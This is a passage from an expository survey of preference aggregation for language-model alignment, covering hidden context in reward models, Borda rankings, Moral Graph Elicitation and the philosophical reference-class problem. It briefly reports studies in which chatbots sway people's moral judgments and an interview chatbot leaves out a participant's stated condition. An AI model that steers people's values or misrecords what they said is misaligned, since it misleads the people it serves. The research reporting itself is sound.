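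The learned ranking matches the averages if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. The values in the table are far from meeting that condition, since the value of bluntness changes by 10 points between the two situations while the value of gentleness stays the same.

A better algorithm can't solve the problem in general, because comparisons record which option people prefer but not how strongly. If the value of bluntness for work drafts were 2.5 instead of 10, every comparison would come out the same, but bluntness would average 1.5 and gentleness would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score in effect converts values to percentiles within each hidden context before averaging them. Extreme values therefore count for less, which limits the influence of people with extreme preferences but also that of a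 minority with a great deal at stake.

Halpern and colleagues bound how bad the outcome can get. Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a sensitivity $\eta$ that rises with how reliably they pick the response they value more. When $\eta$ is large, the best achievable average value can be roughly $\eta$ or more times the Borda winner's, but at most on the order of $\eta^2$ times. With one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee a factor below about $\eta/2$. *Nash learning from human feedback* attains that limit. It trains directly on pairwise preferences without fitting scores, and it can spread its output over several responses when none beats all the others.

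### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. In the mean-and-variance version, each response has a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the predicted probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

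where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Both yield a statistic, $r^2$, for the share of the variation in scores that the visible features explain. A low $r^2$ suggests hidden context.

The method was tested on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When the two halves are mixed, the data doesn't show which criterion each annotator used. The test used pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. It measured the jailbreak rate, which is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher than the safe one.

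| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

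The cautious versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. This ranking method accounts for the whole improvement, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they ranked responses by average score. The experiment scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot.

The $r^2$ of the mean-and-variance model was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had a lower $r^2$ on the mixture than on either dataset alone, but a single value is little evidence of mixing without a comparison, since the categorical model also scored 0.53 on harmlessness data alone.

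Caution suits this dataset because a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one. It would not suit the drafts. Because 40% of the people there place no value on bluntness, a cautious ranking puts gentleness first for everyone, including those who value bluntness at 10. The method can detect that a context is missing, but it still gives everyone the same ranking.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that multiplying every predicted mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the size of the standard deviations. They solve this by also labelling whether each response meets a low and a high standard of quality. This ambiguity doesn't affect the $r^2$ values or the cautious rankings from 2023, because neither depends on the common factor.

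A more basic problem is that a split vote has several possible causes. A 50–50 split may mean that people hold settled and opposite views, that everyone answers at random, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices don't contain enough information to distinguish these causes. Asking the same person twice identifies settled views, because people who hold them repeat their answers. Letting people abstain shows who has no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and their model assumes that each person has a stable type. A repeated question has to specify the situation, because otherwise someone who wants bluntness at work and gentleness at home would seem to answer at random.

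Other successors represent the disagreement in more detail. Diffusion reward models predict a distribution with any number of peaks, so they can show that bluntness is worth either 10 or 0 and never 5, which a single bell curve can't. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that multiple peaks appear more often where human raters disagree more. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits several reward models whose combined choices match the observed split, so that each model can represent a coherent view. Methods that sort annotators into types often lack the data they need. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that even finding the best single policy for several types may require annotators' identities, which are often missing.

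### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses are in the pool, so changing the pool can change the ranking. Suppose the language model writing the replies produces four wordings of the gentle reply instead of one, and people split evenly between the wordings. Against the five other replies, each gentle wording wins an average of 0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.9 comparisons, and the blunt reply wins 5 × 0.6 = 3. The blunt reply now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Extra wordings of the questioning reply would help the gentle reply instead.

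*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard training has this weakness and demonstrates it with descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The same model played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. At first, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art scored highest.

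To correct for near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the pool. A near-copy then takes most of its weight from the original and little from the other responses. In the Paris test, the weighted scores barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues present the test as an illustration and draw no conclusion about how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

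When a model serves many contexts, near-duplicates in its preference data can give some contexts extra weight that nobody chose. Procaccia and colleagues point out that the ranked items can also be question-and-answer pairs, and that crowdworkers who write the questions may choose any topic, so popular topics fill more of the pool. Reweighting corrects for this only if the distance measure between texts captures the differences that matter to people. Two identical replies to the same prompt are at distance zero, even if one went to an employee and the other to a mourner. As Halpern and colleagues observe, the designer no longer has to find duplicates but has to decide which responses count as close, much as someone dividing situations into contexts decides which cases belong together.

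### Unanimous judgments and shared parameters

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any score, but a real reward model computes all the scores from one set of parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this alone can break unanimity, meaning that the fitted model can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. In their model, a response's score is the sum of its numerical features, each multiplied by a fitted weight.

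*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with only one person. In a numerical version, response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.1, 0.1). The person's weights are 0.5 and 1, so A is worth 0.5 to them, C is worth 0.05 and B is worth 0. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the Bradley–Terry penalty is smallest at weights of about 0.998 and 0.055. These weights give C a score of about −0.09 and B a score of 0, so B ranks above C even though the person prefers C.

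Because the weights are limited, putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others by about 1 on the first feature, while B and C differ by only 0.1 on each feature. The fit therefore reduces the total penalty most by putting nearly all the weight on the first feature. The same problem can arise when developers set no limit, because disagreement can also keep the weights small. When people are split over a pair, widening the gap between its scores lowers the penalty on one side's answers but raises it on the other's.

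Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to some richer models, including scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features and some small neural networks. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note a wrong parameter value in the original proof by Ge and colleagues, but the theorem still holds once the value is corrected.

Each of the three papers also offers a partial remedy. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that builds the ranking from the top down, favouring responses that win many majority contests and never reversing a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training of linear scores preserves unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and at equal distances. Nasipuri and colleagues penalise the scoring function for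 each unanimous or majority preference it reverses. On real preference data, this penalty produced 16.12% fewer reversals than standard training of a linear model.

Even if every prompt states its context, shared parameters let comparisons from one context affect scores in another. Separate scores for each context would prevent this. Common contexts supply most of the comparisons, and contexts in which responses differ greatly on the features have more influence per comparison. A rare context with subtle differences can therefore end up with a ranking that everyone in it rejects. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and the theorems don't show how often this happens in large models. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, which loosens the constraint that shared parameters impose.

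### Giving the model the context

The most direct remedy for hidden context is to make it an input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into identifying the context and judging the responses given that context. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true difference in value between two responses in context $z$, and $p(z)$ the probability of that context given the prompt. Hats mark the model's estimates. The error in the overall difference is then at most

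$$\sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z) - \hat p(z)|.$$

The first sum is the error in judging responses within contexts, and the second is the error in guessing the context. Using finer contexts tends to reduce the first error and increase the second. If there is only one context, there is nothing to guess. If contexts are so specific that knowing the context means knowing which response is better, guessing the context is as hard as the original problem.

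To measure the first kind of error, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends entirely on the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about vitamins and history is better for a nutrition student, while the one about sales is better for a business student. Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as intended. With the context, an existing reward model built on Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose the better response 86.7% of the time when the context was a one-sentence criterion and 74.9% when it was a description of the situation. Further training on such examples raised these figures to 98.5% and 96.2%. The same training raised accuracy on a separate dataset by other researchers from 67.9% to 78.7%.

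Models often ignored the context they were given. When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate bad responses higher, a model that followed it should have disagreed with most of the original labels. Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 86.5% of them on one benchmark. The specially trained model agreed with 29.3% on that benchmark, but with 51.8% on another.

Guessing the context was harder than using it. On 1,000 comparisons by users of the website Chatbot Arena, the specially trained model predicted the user's preference correctly 77.2% of the time without any context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two responses. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which response the user preferred. That figure is inflated, since the context could reveal the preferred response, but the gap suggests how much a well-chosen context might improve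 accuracy.

A person's earlier choices can also supply context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. The model predicted 52.8% of the choices with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people may be less consistent than a language model acting out a profile.

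Later papers have tried several approaches. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, one for each hidden group of people, and weights them according to the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) aims to infer a new person's scoring function from a few of their comparisons, given to the model as input. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tests whether reward models adjust to a user's values and preferred style. Supplying either one improved accuracy by 12.11% overall, and supplying both improved it further.

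Models still tend to ignore context, at least when they are small. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a model with half a billion parameters examples of a user's past choices and told it to attend to which response the user had preferred, but this instruction did not consistently improve performance. Asking a model to work out for itself what matters can make it less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B chose the best response 57.04% of the time on a standard benchmark, but only 50.63% when it first wrote its own criteria for each query.

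## A system that aggregates within contexts: the moral graph

Experiments by Pitis and colleagues showed that it is hard to guess the context from a finished comparison. Another option is to ask people what matters in a situation and file each answer under that kind of situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built such a system, called *Moral Graph Elicitation*, and tried it on 500 Americans. It produces a *moral graph*, a record of which values people judge wiser than others in which contexts. All three researchers belong to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, and OpenAI funded the work.

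They give two reasons for not simply averaging people's values. People live in different circumstances, so some of their apparent disagreement comes from having different situations in mind. People's values also improve with experience, and an average would give those who have learned most no more influence than anyone else.

### Interviews and values cards

Each participant starts from a *scenario*, a single case in which it is unclear how a chatbot should respond. The trial used three scenarios: a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

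To find a participant's values, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

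People tend to begin with rules or slogans. The chatbot then asks what they pay attention to in similar choices, what good the rule protects, when they have lived by it themselves, or whom they admire for living by it. It uses the answers to collect *attentional policies*, the things a person attends to when choosing, and tries to keep only those the person sees as part of living well. GPT-4 writes these up as a *values card* with a title, a one-line summary and a list of the policies, and the participant can ask for changes. In the trial, 97% of participants reached a finished card.

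The list of policies distinguishes values that share a name. Honesty appears on three cards: one person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and another to a bodily sense of whether they stand behind their own words. In a short talk on the project, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) told listeners that they could ignore a card's title and summary.

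GPT-4 also merges duplicates. If a new card resembles an existing one, the model judges whether people following the two cards would attend to exactly the same things. If so, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. In a later check, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

An interview can still lose something the participant considers essential. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a Christian woman began by calling abortion murder. The chatbot eventually offered her a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT helps users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", although the project was meant to produce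 shared guidance for a model. She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", but the chatbot closed the interview without adding that condition to the card. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success in getting from a slogan to a value, but the missing condition was the context in which she said her value applied.

### Contexts, stories and edges

GPT-4 also writes the contexts, although participants or experts could have done so instead. It turns each scenario into short phrases such as "When advising someone in distress" or "When motivation is an issue", which participants see when they vote. The phrases don't strictly partition the cases, because one case can match several. For example, the girl's question about abortion could come under both distress and making a decision.

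Participants then compare cards by judging which value is wiser, a narrower question than which one they prefer. Klingefjord and colleagues call value A wiser than value B in a context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B against something else that matters. For example, a value about when to put honesty before tact could replace both.

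Because the question is also unfamiliar, participants answer it for a specific story. GPT-4 picks two cards that might be related in this way and describes a fictional person who moves from one to the other. In one example, the context is "When motivation is an issue" and the cards are "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". The model first names what both values are really about, here achievement and personal growth. It then writes what the change clarified and reinterprets each attentional policy for discipline in terms of curiosity. In the story, the narrator sticks to routines to the point of exhaustion. A chat with a friend about astronomy then leads to hours of absorbed research, with no need for discipline.

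Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, did not, or might have. If a majority thinks the person did, the researchers add an *edge* to the graph, an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one, labelled with the context. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, published in October 2023, describes two stricter tests. The researchers dropped an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered.

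An edge can record agreement that a vote between two favourites would miss. The Meaning Alignment Institute found cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different values, but both judged a third value wiser than their own.

### Choosing the winners

To find the winning values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use *PageRank*, an algorithm devised to rank web pages by the links between them. A card scores highly if high-scoring cards point to it. In the standard version, with $n$ cards, the score of card $v$ is

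$$R(v) = \frac{1-d}{n} + d\sum_{u \to v} \frac{R(u)}{L(u)},$$

where the sum runs over the cards $u$ with an edge to $v$, and $L(u)$ is the number of edges leaving $u$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. A card with no outgoing edges shares its score equally among all the cards.

Suppose there are three cards for the context of motivation: Discipline, Curiosity and an invented third, Shared Work, under which a parent does tasks alongside the child. Twenty of the 25 people who read a story about moving from Discipline to Curiosity see a gain in wisdom, as do six of the eight who read about moving from Curiosity to Shared Work. Nobody compares Discipline with Shared Work.

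| | Votes as the wiser value | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | 0 | 0.18 |
| Curiosity | 20 | 0.34 |
| Shared Work | 6 | 0.47 |

Curiosity wins the plain vote count, but Shared Work wins under PageRank because Curiosity passes on the support it receives from Discipline. Shared Work would still win if 2,000 people had voted for Curiosity over Discipline. A card with only one outgoing edge passes the same share of its score along that edge no matter how many votes the edge has, so six votes are enough to decide the winner.

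The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, published before the trial, defends such indirect votes with an example. If Alice judges Betty's value wiser than her own, she endorses Betty's judgment on the matter. If Betty judges Carla's value wiser still, Alice's vote can reasonably count for Carla's value as well. The proposal included an adjustable limit on how far a vote could be passed along such a chain.

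But Alice may approve of Betty's value without trusting Betty's judgment about other values. Majority judgments can also form a Condorcet cycle. Most people could judge Curiosity wiser than Discipline and Shared Work wiser than Curiosity, but still judge Discipline wiser than Shared Work. Asking people to compare Discipline and Shared Work directly would have revealed the cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such chains of judgments hold, and that their evidence covers only a single step.

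A PageRank result can even contradict a unanimous judgment. Suppose seven cards, instead of one, point to Curiosity, and Curiosity still points only to Shared Work. Curiosity now scores 0.333 and Shared Work 0.331, so Curiosity wins even if everyone who compared the two judged Shared Work wiser. Each extra card raises Curiosity's score, but only 85% of the increase passes to Shared Work. The number of such cards depends partly on how readily GPT-4 merges similar ones, so merging can change the winner, much as near-duplicate responses can change a Borda ranking.

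Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that PageRank would bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand, which a rival method based on case law requires. To test this, they found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These participants' most common card, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations. As the researchers added more participants' edges, the card rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The test followed only one of the 20 values these conversations produced, so it shows that PageRank can promote a value held by people with relevant experience, but not that it usually does.

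### Using the graph in a conversation

When someone talks to a chatbot that uses the graph, a language model writes phrases describing the current state of the conversation and matches them to the contexts stored on the edges. It retrieves the winning cards for those contexts, works out which attentional policies apply, and composes a reply. Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4. One of the researchers played a parent whose child did not want to take prescribed Ritalin. None of the three scenarios had mentioned medication.

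The model matches the conversation to a context again at every turn. A user who begins by asking for advice may start to panic, and a different value may then apply. Matching at every turn is finer-grained than sorting whole conversations by topic, but it gives the model more chances to pick the wrong context. The error bound of Pitis and colleagues describes the same trade-off.

PageRank runs separately for each context, so the moral graph aggregates values within contexts. But contexts overlap, so several winning cards can apply to one conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues expect these cards to support each other. If two cards lead to different replies, the votes don't determine which should take priority, so the language model has to choose.

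### The trial

The 500 participants matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. They produced a graph with 85 values and 100 edges. Each participant voted on three stories, which gave about 1,500 votes in total, or at most 15 per edge on average. The graph contained one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its edges when choosing winners. The researchers also left about 4% of conflicts between values unresolved, where a model would have to use its own discretion. The 2023 report gives somewhat different figures. In that report, 71 possible edges had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped two because people disagreed about the direction.

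Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that people agree about values more than their slogans suggest. But the 4% describes only the pairs that participants considered, and GPT-4 had picked those pairs because one value could plausibly be a wiser version of the other. Eighty-five cards make 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 edges cover less than 3% of them. Some of the missing pairs may be the hardest choices. In the parenting scenario, for example, a parent with one free evening may have to choose between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, but the graph doesn't rank these values because neither clarifies the other.

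The near-absence of cycles is weak evidence for the same reason. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected cycles to appear where groups were fighting over power, with each group voting for its own value. But a graph with so few edges gives cycles few chances to form. If the 85 cards formed one connected network, 100 edges would create only 16 independent loops, and a loop is a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way around. Cycles can also arise from sincere judgments, without any power struggle.

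In a survey after the process, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. Each participant also saw their own card beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said their card had ended up in a fair position.

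The paper overstates that last figure in two places. The abstract describes it as the share of people who thought the whole graph was fair, but people were asked only about one card and its two neighbours. An appendix describes it as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the wiser one over their own, but a person can think that a vote placed their value fairly and still prefer that value.

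For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies with *Collective Constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic published in 2023. Participants vote on one another's short statements on the website Polis, and the statements with broad support become principles for training a model. Each study had 300 participants, again representative of the United States. One repeated Anthropic's question about rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion scenario. The moral graph scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, such as whether people trusted the process.

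The two methods differed in more than how they combined values. The moral graph's participants had a private conversation with an attentive chatbot and read polished cards. In the abortion study on Polis, the opening statements were the first 25 replies from the chatbot interviews, given before the chatbot had asked any follow-up questions. Participants may have preferred the conversation and the better writing rather than the graph. They were also rating a process whose results they had not experienced. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself predicted that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

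### Were the values specific to a context?

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted cards to be *fine-grained*, giving clear guidance about particular situations, and *generalisable*, useful in situations nobody had considered. To test generalisability, they showed participants a mix of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and asked which were wise to apply in their own scenario. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their scenario and 38.3% of the cards written for another. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the cards generalise.

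The same result could mean that the cards were not very specific. If a card about homework suits a question about abortion as well as a card about abortion does, then knowing which scenario a card came from doesn't help in deciding where to use it. A card with broad advice, such as recommending that ChatGPT listen carefully, might do well in all three scenarios, and there would then be little reason to collect values separately for each.

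The researchers' method of selecting cards also made equal rates more likely. They took the 12 cards that participants had chosen most often per viewing and the 12 newest, and showed each participant the six of these closest in meaning to that participant's own card. A card from another scenario therefore appeared only if it resembled something the participant valued. This would have excluded most cards that made sense only in their original scenario before anyone could reject them. With six cards for each of 500 people, the test could also have missed a real difference of about three percentage points, though not a large one.

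Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards, which supports the researchers' reading because it shows they were not approving everything. Scenarios also differ from contexts. A card about comforting people in distress might suit both a frightened girl and an overwhelmed parent, but not someone asking about weapons, or the same parent once calm. Values could therefore depend heavily on context and still apply across many scenarios.

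A better test would show people the same two cards in two different contexts and see whether their judgment reversed. Participants might judge Curiosity wiser than Discipline when a child is bored, but Discipline wiser when the child has an exam the next day. Frequent reversals would show that one global ranking loses information. If reversals were rare, a single graph without context labels might work nearly as well. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such comparison. They list winning cards for different contexts, but participants compared different pairs of cards in different contexts, so the winners could differ even if nobody's judgment depended on the context.

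Values cards may also generalise well across contexts, because they describe what to attend to instead of what to do. As the cake example showed, one value can lead to different choices in different circumstances, so people may agree on a card even where they would vote for different actions. Klingefjord and colleagues note that they can adjust how specific the cards are by changing the chatbot's instructions. Broader cards will produce more agreement and generalise further, but they will give less guidance in any particular case.

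### What the language model decides

People supply the answers and the votes. GPT-4 conducts the interviews, writes and merges the cards, names the contexts, picks the pairs to compare and writes the stories. Before the trial, the Institute worried that the chatbot might "lead the witness" and give people cards that did not represent their real position. Participants approved of their cards, but that only partly resolves this worry, because people may also approve of a flattering description that someone else wrote.

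The stories are the step most open to criticism. Klingefjord and colleagues instruct the model to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants hear the case for only one side. One could easily write a story opposite to the astronomy one, about someone who drifts from one enthusiasm to the next, finishes nothing, and then achieves what they had always wanted through discipline. If readers approved of both stories, their votes would reflect the storytelling rather than the values. Showing each version to a random half of the participants would measure the effect. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise the risk, call for research on how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations.

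Two other experiments, neither involving moral graphs, suggest that a process that relies on a chatbot to record people's values may also change those values. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people's judgments even when it came without an argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found effects that outlasted the conversation.

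Klingefjord and colleagues list further limits. All participants were American, and the interviews may work less well in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. Participants said which values they would use in responding, but the best values for a language model may differ, for instance when it plays a role like a therapist's. Nobody had trained a model on the graph at the time of the paper, so the trial tested how people felt about the graph, not how a model trained on it would behave.

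### After the trial

The researchers planned to close that gap. In 2023 the Institute proposed building a graph from 100 scenarios instead of three, with participants from around the world, and training a version of ChatGPT on it. The 2024 paper mentions ongoing work on a model trained on a larger graph. *Wise AI*, a grant proposal by Klingefjord, describes a plan to train an open model on synthetic data, meaning data that a language model generates. It also warns that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected to improve on existing methods.

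In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model that came out of this work. Its developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and gathered questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory. For each question, a language model described the user's situation, identified what was important to attend to, and wrote a reply on that basis. The trained model marks parts of its replies with the situation and the attentional policy behind them. In one example, it links a sentence about extreme sports to the situation "forbidden thrills" and to the feeling of being fully alive.

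WiseLLama therefore keeps the format of the values cards, including the context labels, but drops the aggregation. Its training data contain no interviews with the public and no votes on which values are wiser. A reader can see which value a response is supposed to follow, but can't trace it to anyone who holds it. Being able to do so was one of the main attractions of the original graph. The model's performance also can't show whether votes from 500 people, or 50,000, would improve a chatbot's behaviour.

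The Institute has since made the moral graph part of a broader programme. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that aligning an AI system with its operator is not enough, because the operator may be a company or government whose goals conflict with what people value. A person's wish for friendship can become a count of daily users on a platform and then quarterly revenue in a market. *Full-stack alignment* means aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time.

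Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to each other. Preference rankings, by contrast, leave out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks it below, the rankings don't show what either group hopes to protect. Written principles leave too much open to interpretation. A model told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain the ideas behind them, or refuse. The paper's main case study, the moral graph, is a thick model because it restricts what a value can look like and records which values people regard as improvements on others.

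As part of the programme, Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could use moral graphs to negotiate on citizens' behalf when events move too fast for a vote, extending people's known values to new situations. Such a representative would depend heavily on values carrying over from one context to another, and the comparison of 38.2% with 38.3% is only weak evidence that they do. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Its open questions include whether methods like Moral Graph Elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations, and what formal guarantees they could offer.

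One of the paper's criticisms of written principles also applies to the moral graph. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long conversation with a chatbot, it is hard to tell a person's own preferences from suggestions they merely accepted. Values cards also come from conversations with a chatbot, which proposes the wording and asks the participant to agree.

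## Is there a correct way to divide situations?

In the moral graph trial, GPT-4 named the contexts, and one question could match several names. Other names would have divided the same questions differently. Philosophers have long asked whether any such division is correct, because every case fits many descriptions and the verdict can depend on which description people use.

Suppose a programmer whose father died last week asks an assistant to review some code. This request is both a code review and a conversation with someone who is grieving. In the earlier example, ten people voted 6 to 4 for bluntness in the first context and 9 to 1 for gentleness in the second.

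### One person in two classes

In probability theory, this is called the *reference class problem*. In a made-up example in *The Logic of Chance*, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn supposed that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Should John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, go there?

Given only these two figures, the success rate among people like Smith, who are English and have tuberculosis, could be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose 10,000 English people and 10,000 people with tuberculosis have moved to Madeira, and 1,000 people belong to both groups. The move helped 1,000 of the English people. If those are the 1,000 who also have tuberculosis, the success rate among people like Smith is 100%. The move harmed 1,000 of the people with tuberculosis. If those are the 1,000 who are also English, the rate is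 0%.

Hans Reichenbach advised in 1949 using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Here neither class is narrower than the other, and nobody has statistics on the overlap. Narrowing a class also leaves fewer people in it. A class that contains only Smith has a rate of either 0 or 100%, and he can find out which only by going. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that a version of the problem also affects the main alternatives to defining probability as a frequency. He treats the probability of an outcome *given* a class as basic, so "What is Smith's probability?" is an incomplete question.

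We could safely use a class if no way of subdividing it would change the frequency. But *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that this condition must hold for every possible partition, so nobody can verify it with finite data and computation.

Groups that aggregate values have an advantage over Smith because they can ask people directly about bereaved programmers. But the answer still covers a category, and some people in it want sympathy while others want to think about something else for an hour. The groups also have a disadvantage, because no later event will show whether "code review" was the right description, whereas Smith's health will eventually show whether going was a mistake.

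### Relevant descriptions

Anscombe (1958) argued in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, against both Kant and Mill, that moral rules have the same difficulty. Kant's test is whether you could will your *maxim*, the principle you are acting on, as a law for everyone. Anscombe called the test useless "without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of the act. Suppose you tell a murderer that the friend hiding in your house has left. The maxim of lying whenever it suits you fails the test, since nobody would believe anybody if everyone did that, but the maxim of lying to murderers to save their victims plausibly passes. Kant condemned the lie, and in Anscombe's view it never occurred to him that "a lie" might not be the relevant description.

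On Anscombe's reading, Mill says to follow a principle of utility if exactly one applies to an act, and to calculate the consequences if none applies or several conflict. But one can describe almost any act so that several principles cover it, and Mill gives no rule for choosing between the descriptions.

Adding detail doesn't rule out further exceptions. If a grocer delivers the potatoes I ordered, I ordinarily owe the grocer money. But I don't if we were filming a scene for an amateur film, unless we had agreed that I would pay for any props I kept. Anscombe argues more generally that we can always imagine a further context that changes how we interpret the last one, so we can't provide for every exception.

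Onora O'Neill defended Kant against Anscombe's challenge in *Acting on Principle* (1975, published under the name Onora Nell). She argued that the relevant description is the one in the maxim the person actually acts on, so a liar can't pass Kant's test by inventing a more flattering maxim afterwards. She returned to the challenge in *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2010). In her work on practical judgement, she stresses that people deciding what to do have no finished act to describe, and are looking for an act that respects all of their principles.

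This reply works better for one person's decision than for a group's. A callous person's maxim may leave out what matters, such as the listener's grief. A group also has no single maxim. Of the six people who voted for blunt code reviews, some may have meant "help the programmer fix the bug" and others "don't waste the programmer's time", and these principles could lead to different reviews when the programmer is in mourning. A group that sets policy in advance also has to classify other people's situations, which requires describing them.

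### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, holds that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he says that if I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if you stole the book from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a weak reason that the library's claim outweighs. Similarly, pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. Dancy finds the same pattern in reasons for belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

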